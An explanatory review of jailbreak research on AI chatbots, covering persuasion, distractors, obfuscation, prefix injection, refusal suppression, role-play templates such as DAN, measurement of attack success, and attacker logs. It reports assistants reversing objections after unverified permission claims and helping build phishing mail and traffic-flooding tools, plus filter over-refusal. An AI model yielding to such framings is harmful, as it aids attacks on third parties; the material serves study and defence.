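# Jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, irrelevant content and wordiness to get past safety training

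## Safety training, filters and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt altered to get an AI chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks end in strings of nonsense characters that a program found by search. Others use ordinary, readable language to argue for the request, bury it among unrelated material, or restate it at many times its length. People can write these without technical skill, and a simple filter may not detect them.

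### How a model comes to refuse

Chatbots run on language models, programs that take in text and continue it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the training procedure runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its prediction of the next token. The pretrained model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a quarrel, but it does not reliably answer questions, because the text after a question in the training data might be an answer or another question.

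Developers then teach the model to follow instructions. They usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample requests paired with good answers, and often add a further round of training that shifts it towards the answers people prefer (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025, *Guarding the Guardrails*).

Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, using much the same methods. Human raters, or another AI model in their place, compare possible answers and rate the refusal higher when the request is for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) treats language modelling, instruction following and safety as separate objectives that a single model must meet at once. In practice, developers may mix the later stages.

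Safety training only has to make a refusal the more likely continuation; it does not have to delete anything the model learned in pretraining. Because a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

### Where filters sit

A filter is a separate program or model that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them. An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. Giarrusso and colleagues list OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to do this checking, as examples. A harmful request may therefore have to get past the input filter, the model's own tendency to refuse, and the output filter. Each can fail while the others still work. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Fable 5, a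 model from the AI company Anthropic, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing the model past its refusals leaves the separate filters running.

Filters sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the developer chooses which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the filters that screen that model for dangerous cybersecurity work. They block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The system passes blocked requests to a less capable model. A user with a harmless question experiences this as over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

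### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. In their setting, the attacker can use only the chat window and cannot see the model's internals or edit its standing instructions or the message history. The attacker can, however, read the reply to one P′ and then try another.

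Suppose the plain request P is the harmless "Call me a jerk", which Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School used in persuasion experiments, and the chatbot declines. If some longer P′ gets the chatbot to call the user a jerk, the jailbreak has worked. If the chatbot instead explains where the word "jerk" comes from, it has neither refused nor complied, and Wei and colleagues would label the outcome unclear. They did not grade answers for quality or accuracy, which greatly affects the numbers.

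There are several ways to turn P into P′. A persuasive cue leaves the four words of the request unchanged and adds a social or logical reason to comply, such as a claim that a respected expert vouches for the request or that other chatbots have already gone along with it. Distractors also leave the four words unchanged, but they surround the request with unrelated content instead of giving a reason to comply. For example, the request might appear between a question about sourdough and a list of rivers to put in order.

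Obfuscation replaces the words of a request but keeps the meaning. The user might write "Call me a jerk" in code or in another language, or describe the insult without naming it. A wordy prompt makes the same request in a long paragraph of official-sounding prose. It need not contain an argument or change the subject, but it is longer than the plain request and uses different vocabulary. A program that searched for the word "jerk" would catch the persuasive and distracting prompts, but might miss the obfuscated and wordy ones.

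### Neighbouring attacks

Machine-optimised suffixes look quite different and usually read as gibberish. A program searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. The search needs heavy computation and, in its best-known form, access to the internals of some model, but attackers can also try the finished string on other models.

In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as somebody else, such as a criminal or an AI without rules. Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent, and the user states it in full only late in the conversation or not at all. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian-English model and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each.

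Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim, not the attacker. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to summarise a web page in which somebody else has hidden instructions for the model. The instructions may request an ordinary task that the model would not normally refuse, such as sending an email, but the request does not come from the user.

These categories overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, but several of the prompts discussed here fit more than one. They class requests framed as academic research under impersonation and fictional scenarios, although the research framing also gives the model a reason to comply. They group distractors with very long prompts that push a model towards the limit of the text it can handle, and rewording that keeps the intent with encodings and misspellings. A wordy prompt could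 fit either family. Attackers also combine techniques, and the tools that researchers use to test one technique can introduce another. For example, a program that makes a request persuasive often paraphrases all of it, which makes it hard to tell from an experiment whether the persuasion or the new wording made the jailbreak work.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests and not attacks. For example, if an attacker sends 50 requests ten times each and 30 of the requests get exactly one harmful answer, the rate is 60%, although the model refused 470 times out of 500.

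The number of tries therefore matters a great deal. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent try has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With a 1% chance per try, it rises to about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392.

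In practice, tries are not independent when an attacker revises the prompt after every refusal, and some requests are harder than others. If half the requests have a 20% chance per try and the other half have none, the average chance for a single try is still 10%, but the average chance of success within ten tries is only about 45%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this variation between requests in Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download. When they made the model's word choices more random, the single-try success rate stayed at around 20%, except at the most extreme settings. The success rate over 49 tries still rose, because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one.

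The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. An earlier paper had reported 89% success for its own method, which varied the settings for that randomness, against 31% for gibberish suffixes, and concluded that its method was the more effective. Its method got 392 answers per request and the suffixes got one. Chouldechova and colleagues then went further and used no jailbreak at all. They sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another team had reported 88% for its best jailbreak of the same model, with a different judge. So a jailbreak tested over many tries needs comparing with the plain request sent equally often, and a good many published rates lack that comparison. (Some of the 160 requests were not harmful to begin with, which flatters every number here. One asked for tips on using adult dating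 apps.)

The choice of judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance, can change the measured success rate just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small downloadable models and scored the answers in three ways. Translating requests into less widely used languages had a 96.0% success rate when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

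Persuasive prompts scored highest of the eight under the language-model judge, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under the third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. Nobody checked either judge against human labels in this experiment, so it doesn't show which figure is more accurate. For the 52.7% figure, each request also had five chances to succeed, one with each persuasion technique.

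A judge that is fairly accurate overall can still distort a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other.

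This research repeatedly uses two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 with their work on gibberish suffixes. It contains near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues, among others, use a trimmed set of 50 requests. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is a standard framework for comparing attacks and refusals across models.

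### The June 2026 withdrawal

Jailbreaks became a matter of national policy in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners, with fewer. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed that evening. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to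 a suspected jailbreak, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic maintains that the finding was minor and that weaker models could do the same. The company has an interest in that judgement, but the government did lift the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

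## Jailbreak prompts written by users and attackers, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users soon began posting prompts that got past its refusals. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking the chatbot gained 12,800 members in six months. Many of the prompts were templates with a gap at the end where anyone could paste a request, whether as mild as "Call me a jerk" or much more harmful. The best-known template told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who supposedly did not have to follow OpenAI's rules.

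### The first classification

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) was the first systematic attempt to sort these prompts. Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 of them, up to late April 2023, from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Three of the researchers classified the prompts separately, compared their results and revised the categories, repeating this until they agreed on ten patterns in three broad types.

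They called the largest type pretending. These prompts change the setting of the request, usually by giving the model a character to play, but still ask for the same answer. Attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as translating a passage or continuing a story, that leads it to produce the answer. Unlike an added distractor, the new task contains the harmful request. Privilege escalation tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply, for example because it is running in a special mode.

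Pretending appeared in 97.4% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18.0% and attention shifting in 6.4%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some prompts combined types, although 77.6% used only pretending. Liu and colleagues think pretending was the most common type because it is easy to write. A translation trick is harder because the attacker has to know two languages.

They then tried every prompt with 40 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited, five times each, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. On GPT-4, the jailbreaks succeeded 74.6% of the time, and the plain questions, asked without a jailbreak, succeeded 29.0% of the time. The 29.0% is misleadingly high because GPT-4 answered every plain question about political campaigning and government decisions. Without those two categories, the jailbreaks succeeded 66.1% of the time and the plain questions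 5.3%.

Two patterns of privilege escalation succeeded most often, just over 93% of the time, though one of them covered only two prompts. Liu and colleagues attributed this success partly to complexity, since such prompts usually involved pretending as well. Complexity could also backfire, because when a prompt hid the request inside a computer program, ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the request. That pattern succeeded least often, 69.0% of the time, and also covered only two prompts.

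Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN that users had posted within about ten days of one another. Version 5.0 worked 93 times out of 200 and version 9.0 worked every time. The researchers tested all four versions later, and they suspect that OpenAI had already begun blocking the older wordings. The newest version may have done best because OpenAI had not yet blocked its wording, rather than because prompt writers had steadily improved.

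### A year of shared prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered a much larger collection of 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels to find the jailbreaks, counting any post that had a jailbreak tag or appeared in a forum devoted to jailbreaks. This gave 1,405 jailbreak prompts, or 9.3% of the total.

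To check the labels, three people independently classified a random sample of 200 prompts labelled as jailbreaks and 200 labelled as ordinary. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.925, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is very high, but it measures how closely the three agreed with one another, not how often the users' labels were right.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later re-labelled 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks in the published data, and the results suggest that the label covered several kinds of text. There were 938 universal jailbreaks, which work with whatever request the user adds. Another 1,036 entries, all from the prompt-sharing website FlowGPT, were single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. The rest included harmful requests with no jailbreak around them, harmless prompts, and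 instructions for the human user. Shen and colleagues analysed a smaller set of 1,405, so these proportions do not apply exactly to their results.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once. Another 28 refined and shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific, a Discord user, posted 36 over 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

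The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others, and linked pairs that were similar enough, to see which prompts descended from which. This produced 131 groups, about 91% of which had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The prompts in the eleven larger groups circulated for 208 days on average, across seven sources and 24 accounts. The method detects copies and edits of the same text, so it would put prompts that express the same idea in different words into different groups.

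The collection also leans towards prompts that people were willing to publish. Some Discord users asked others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection, and one family of prompts appeared on Reddit 142 days after it appeared on Discord.

### Strategies and their combinations

The earliest of the large groups contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. These prompts average 426 tokens and rely mainly on giving the model a character and repeating that the character need not obey the rules. Shen and colleagues label another group "Advanced". Its prompts average 934 tokens and combine several techniques. They tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, claim that a special mode is on, falsely explain why the model has no information about that mode, and insist on an answer even if the model has to invent one.

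Other groups of prompts place all the remaining devices in a fictional world, or ask for two answers from characters who disagree. Prompts in one group include the claim that the conversation is an exception to the usual ethical rules. This claim is close to a bare persuasive cue, but the templates that use it usually contain much other material.

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven large groups and tried these 55 prompts with 390 questions, five times each. GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer 68.5% of the time on average with the jailbreaks and 41.0% without them, and the best prompts succeeded almost every time. As in Liu and colleagues' tests, the model rarely refused some of the questions even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity, which the model normally refused. They lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%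 for political lobbying, partly because some templates gave the model a character with such a narrow focus that it declined to write campaign emails.

Less popular prompts worked nearly as well on GPT-3.5, where a random sample of 129 from the smaller groups scored 64.4%. Both sets were less effective on the version of the model that OpenAI released in November 2023. The large groups' average fell to 10.3%, although paraphrasing the prompts recovered part of the loss.

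The researchers also looked at whether jailbreaks differ in meaning from ordinary prompts. They used a language model to convert each prompt into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. Most jailbreaks appeared near ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of these ordinary prompts also ask ChatGPT to play a character, but for innocent reasons. A filter based on general theme would therefore have trouble separating the two.

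This may slightly overstate the difficulty. Piet and colleagues point out that the harmless prompts in the collection came from forums mostly devoted to role-play and world-building. Jailbreaks might stand out more among everyday requests for recipes, essays and bug fixes.

### Length and success

Jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of the ordinary prompts. The average rose over the year and peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that people were writing longer prompts to get past stronger safeguards.

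That may be what happened, but these figures do not show that length makes a jailbreak work, because the averages include failed jailbreaks as well as successful ones. When Shen and colleagues compared length with success rate, they found a rank correlation of only 0.156. (A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the prompts by length and by success rate gives the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.) If length and success were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would still turn up about a quarter of the time. With only 55 prompts from the large groups, the test could also have missed a moderate correlation, since the result is just about compatible with a true value of 0.4.

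Even a strong correlation between length and success would be hard to interpret, because longer prompts usually contain more persuasive techniques. The "Advanced" prompts are twice as long as the original DAN prompts because they make more claims, and any of those claims could explain their success. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to pad a prompt without adding a new argument, character or instruction.

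A change in where the jailbreaks came from could also explain the growth in average length over the year. Until August 2023 most came from Reddit and Discord, but from September websites supplied more than 75% of them. All of the single-purpose role-plays that Piet and colleagues set aside came from one of those websites, FlowGPT, and many were long stories. The average could have jumped in September without anybody lengthening an existing prompt.

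The timing of the updates is also weak evidence. OpenAI's announcements in the three peak months covered topics such as developer tools, new models, and image and voice features, so it is hard to tie a peak to a particular change in safeguards. The large groups also did not appear in order of prompt length. The group with the longest prompts, averaging 1,122 tokens, dates from February 2023, and the group with the shortest, averaging 328 tokens, dates from April.

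### Logs from attackers' machines

Criminals may write jailbreak prompts quite differently from people who post templates for strangers. The most direct evidence about criminals comes from Talos, the threat-research group of the technology company Cisco. AI coding tools save what the user types in logs on the machine where they run. Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* (August 2026) draws on logs and related files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed these files online through their own security mistakes, as a Talos researcher explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

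The researchers found that most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model went ahead. They found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers said they owned the equipment they were attacking. Others said the work was part of a capture-the-flag competition, where players break into systems built for the purpose, or a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

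In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme wanted to send what looked like account notices to people who had never signed up. The assistant objected and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the site. The assistant reversed its position because of this one unverified claim, and came up with its own explanation for why the data files carried other businesses' names.

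Another attacker was building a tool to flood computers with traffic and told the model that the tool was for testing a home network's defences. The model objected repeatedly once the conversation made the real purpose clear, but by then it had written the basic tool.

Attackers also used methods that had little to do with persuasion. Some split a job across several sessions so that no single request looked alarming, and some replaced offensive-sounding verbs with neutral ones. One wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's memory file, which the model reads at the start of every session. The attacker's message can then be very short while the model still works from a long text saved between sessions.

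The Talos findings are case studies, with no success rates or refusal counts. The sample includes only people who left their files exposed, and more careful attackers may write differently. Some may have been legitimate security testers. For at least one operation, the researchers recovered instruction files and tools but no conversation. No one sent the same requests without the claims of permission, so some of the models might have complied anyway.

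Models sometimes resisted. Several asked for proof of authorisation, and one kept refusing until the attacker switched to an uncensored model.

Claims of permission also suit security work, where permission determines whether a request is legitimate and honest professionals make such claims every day. The Talos logs are therefore weak evidence of how well these claims would work for other requests, such as one for hate speech.

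Google Threat Intelligence Group, which monitors hackers' use of the company's Gemini models, described attackers using the same tactic by posing as students in capture-the-flag competitions or as security researchers. Google says one attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then asked again as a supposed competitor, got useful help, and reused the story for several weeks. This is closer to a comparison than anything in the Talos report, because much the same request failed without the claim and worked with it, but with only one try each way, the difference could be luck. The practice continued in May 2026, when the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) included an example, three sentences long as published, in which an attacker cast the model as a security expert.

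### Whether prompts grew longer

Records of ordinary chatbot use show little sign that prompts are becoming more elaborate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined a sample of about 104,000 conversations from 2.2 million collected from six public datasets. Messages in successful jailbreaks were only slightly longer than ordinary ones. A randomly chosen jailbreak message was longer than a randomly chosen ordinary message about 60% of the time. Differences on most other measures of complexity, such as how predictable the text was, were negligible. Only one dataset had dates covering a long enough period to check for a trend, and the complexity of users' messages in it barely changed.

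The weakness of this study is its definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic score rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the answer was toxic too. By this definition, a long, polite template would count as ordinary conversation, and a user who typed a crude insult and got one back could count as a successful jailbreaker. The result is decent evidence that rude users did not become more elaborate, but much weaker evidence about the people who wrote templates.

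There is less evidence from forums after 2023. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks that people posted online between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models. Psychological attacks worked better than technical ones such as encoding. But the researchers count role-play and storytelling as psychological manipulation, so the category includes long fictional set-ups as well as one-line appeals.

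Jailbreaks grew longer, at most, among the templates that people shared in 2023, and the move to FlowGPT may explain some of that growth. People used short appeals in 2025 and 2026 against much newer models. Nobody has followed the same population of users across all four years, so it is impossible to say whether such appeals became more or less common.

The two bodies of evidence probably differ largely because the writers have different needs. A template has to work for strangers, with whatever request they paste into it, so its writer has good reason to combine many techniques. An attacker with one particular task can choose a claim that fits it and try another if the model refuses.

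## A 2023 test of thirty jailbreaks and two explanations for them

The templates people shared online show which jailbreaks were popular, but not why they worked. In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, used them to design new jailbreaks, and tested those on leading chatbots alongside four templates from JailbreakChat. Many later studies use their terms.

### Competing objectives

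The first explanation is competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims rarely conflict in everyday use. A jailbreak sets the first two against safety, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless instruction or writing an unlikely continuation of the text so far.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, the last stage of that training maximises

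R − βD + γL

where R scores how much people would prefer the answer, D measures how far the model has drifted from its earlier version, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The numbers β and γ set how much the last two count. Safety training works through R, while D and L pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. A larger model trained in this way has the same conflict, so Wei and colleagues did not expect growth in model size to remove it.

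One jailbreak built on this idea, prefix injection, tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Suppose the request is "Call me a jerk". The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model's training in following instructions makes it more likely to obey. A refusal would be an odd way to continue after that opening, so pretraining makes the insult more likely. Another jailbreak, refusal suppression, forbids the words and phrases that refusals usually contain.

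If this explanation is right, the content of the added instruction should matter. An instruction of similar length and layout that creates no conflict should have little effect.

### Mismatched generalisation

The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. A model may therefore understand a harmful request written in a form missing from its safety training, and answer it as it would any other.

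Obfuscation is the clearest case. Some methods change characters, for example by replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, removing the vowels, or writing the request in Morse code or a simple cipher. Others change words, by swapping a sensitive word for a milder synonym or splitting it into pieces for the model to put back together. Others change the whole prompt, by translating it or asking the model to invent a disguise it can read later. When Wei and colleagues asked Claude for such a disguise, it sometimes used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

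This explanation predicts that obfuscation will fail on a model that cannot decode the disguised request. A more capable model could then be easier to jailbreak than a weaker one, at least until its developer adds safety training examples disguised in the same way.

### How the researchers ran the test

The test mainly targeted GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and included the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. The thirty methods include the plain request, as a control, and several weakened versions of other attacks. One method edits the model's standing instructions, which an ordinary user cannot do.

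Wei and colleagues tried every method on 32 harmful requests. They took sixteen from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other sixteen from Anthropic's records of people trying to make its models misbehave. The companies had used such requests to improve their safety training, so these should have been hard cases for an attacker. The researchers ran each combination of method and request once on each model, with the randomness in the model's word choices turned off. They labelled the answers by hand because many were encoded or garbled.

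The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests for which each prompt got a harmful answer. Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Prefix injection, opening changed to "Hello!" | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
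| Refusal suppression, rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64, for both request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Distractors | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| Distractors, altered version | 19% | 0% | 19% |
| Unrelated poems | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| AIM, a popular role-play template | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Three techniques combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |

The researchers then tested the three most successful methods on 317 further requests written by GPT-4. They had already removed any request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak, and they did not look at the requests until they had collected the answers. The combination of five techniques succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so its success did not depend on the original 32 requests.

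Results from the weakened versions support the competing objectives explanation. Changing the opening to "Hello!" removed most of the effect of prefix injection on GPT-4, and reversing the rules removed all of the effect of refusal suppression. Prefix injection never worked on Claude, so the comparison can't test the explanation on that model.

The Base64 results fit mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never complied with encoded requests and refused few of them. Wei and colleagues labelled 91% of its answers unclear, and it also failed a harmless test question in Base64. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. GPT-4 and Claude both read a simple letter cipher badly, and 62% of GPT-4's answers and 91% of Claude's were unclear when requests used it. For example, one answer to a question about buying unlicensed guns listed websites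 for downloading fonts.

Wei and colleagues also concluded that encoding the request matters more than asking for an encoded answer, but the evidence for this is thin. Encoding only the request succeeded three times out of 32 on GPT-4 and never on Claude, while encoding only the answer succeeded twice on GPT-4 and once on Claude. Doing both was far more effective than doing either alone.

### What the distractor prompts contained

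Distractors raised the success rate from 3% to 44% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 47% on Claude. Wei and colleagues describe the technique as many random requests in a row, but the prompt in their appendix asks for only three harmless pieces of writing and tells the model to answer the harmful request partway through one of them. If the request were "Call me a jerk", the model would have to insult the user in the middle of a text about something else.

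The altered version, which reached 19% and 0%, began with one unrelated request, followed by the harmful request on its own and then an instruction cancelling the unrelated one. This prompt was shorter, had one unrelated request instead of three, no longer made the harmful request part of another task, and left the model nothing unrelated to write. Any of these changes could explain the drop.

The prompt with unrelated poems asked for three poems on harmless subjects and, separately, a prose answer to the harmful request. The model again had three unrelated things to write, but the success rate was only 12% on both main targets. This suggests that placing the harmful request inside another task mattered more than the number of distractors, although the switch from prose to verse could also have made a difference.

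If so, the 44% and 47% are weak evidence that distraction itself makes a model comply. Wei and colleagues list distractors under mismatched generalisation, because safety training probably contained few such prompts. But a prompt that hides the request inside a harmless task also gives the model an instruction it cannot fully follow without answering the request, which fits the competing objectives explanation.

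Unrelated material can make refusal more likely. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes an experiment that added unrelated text to prompts that automated jailbreak tools had already rewritten. Refusal rates did not fall consistently, and some rose. The researchers suggest that the extra text makes the traces of a jailbreak easier for the model to detect. This explanation is a guess, but the result is evidence against a general rule that more distraction makes a model less safe.

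### Combinations and role-play

The most effective prompts combined techniques. The combination of three joined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64, and succeeded on 56% of the requests with GPT-4, against 34% for its best component. Sending the three separately would also have given the attacker more chances. If they worked independently of one another, at least one would succeed on

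1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.34) ≈ 61%

of the requests. On GPT-4, then, the combined prompt did about as well in one try as the separate prompts would have done in three. On Claude the same sum gives 48%, and the combination reached 66%, so there the techniques seem to have strengthened one another.

Claude did much better against role-play. Wei and colleagues report a 0% success rate for all the role-play attacks on it, but their detailed results show that one of the four templates succeeded on three of the 32 requests. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. Two of the templates also stopped Claude from answering the harmless test question, so that training may have taught it to react to the templates as much as to the requests inside them.

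The protection did not extend to other methods. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got a harmful answer from Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4. An attacker who did not know in advance which prompt would work might have needed up to 28 tries. The plain request was tried only once, but with randomness turned off, repeating it would have added little.

These scores also do not reflect the quality of the answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that common scoring methods rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges did, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports this problem especially for ciphers and less widely used languages, where answers were often much poorer than the low refusal rates suggested. The combinations tested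 in 2023 all included Base64, so their scores may reflect whether a model refused more than how useful its answers were.

### Combined attacks on newer models

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) tested whether combinations still beat single techniques on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The attack combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role for the model to play, and a demand that it rate its own confidence. The success rate rose from 14.3% with the table alone to 71.4% with all three.

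Those percentages are based on very few cases. The researchers wrote 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the percentages match success in one of the seven categories for one prompt and five for the other. If the two prompts were equally effective, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

The comparison between techniques is also incomplete. The table and the demand for a self-rating together reached five categories, and adding the expert role did not increase that number. Shida and colleagues report a result for only one technique used alone, the contrasting table, so the self-rating might have done as well alone as in any combination.

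They attribute the result to mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training covered each technique but not the mixtures. They also offer a different explanation, that several demands at once overload the model's reasoning about safety. A third possibility is that the model complies because the contrasting table presents the harmful answer as teaching material. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

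A larger study suggests that most combinations do not help. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied every ordered pair of twelve simple techniques, 132 in all, to the 520 AdvBench requests. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs kept both techniques recognisable and worked better than either one alone. No pair did so on all three models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chatbot).

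Roughly half the pairs dropped out of the comparison because a language model did the rewriting, and one rewrite often removed the other. Wei and colleagues had instead picked techniques that could be used together in one prompt. In Bugnot and colleagues' tests, a fictional setting alone succeeded between 47% and 70% of the time, and usually did worse when added to a weaker technique. So a carefully built combination can be very effective, but simply adding techniques together is not a dependable way to get one.

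The 2023 success rates are out of date. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested a set of fixed disguises and templates, including encodings, split words, role-play and requests for encyclopedia articles, on two of Anthropic's recent models. These produced a harmful answer in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number on Fable 5. At least four of five judge models had to agree that an answer was harmful. Prompts that an attacking model wrote to persuade the target had higher success rates, at 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. The rate reached 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1, but a different model wrote the prompts for that test.

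### Whether the explanations predict anything

Either explanation is easy to fit to a jailbreak that has already worked. If the model complied, then its training to be helpful must have outweighed its safety training, or its safety training must not have covered that kind of prompt. An explanation is useful only if it helps researchers predict which prompts will succeed.

Wei and colleagues' two explanations pass this test in part. They guided the design of new attacks, several of which worked, and the weakened versions mostly failed as expected. The researchers also used the explanations to forecast that future models would learn to read ciphers that GPT-4 could not, and that each new skill would need its own safeguards. They therefore argue that safeguards must be as capable as the model they protect.

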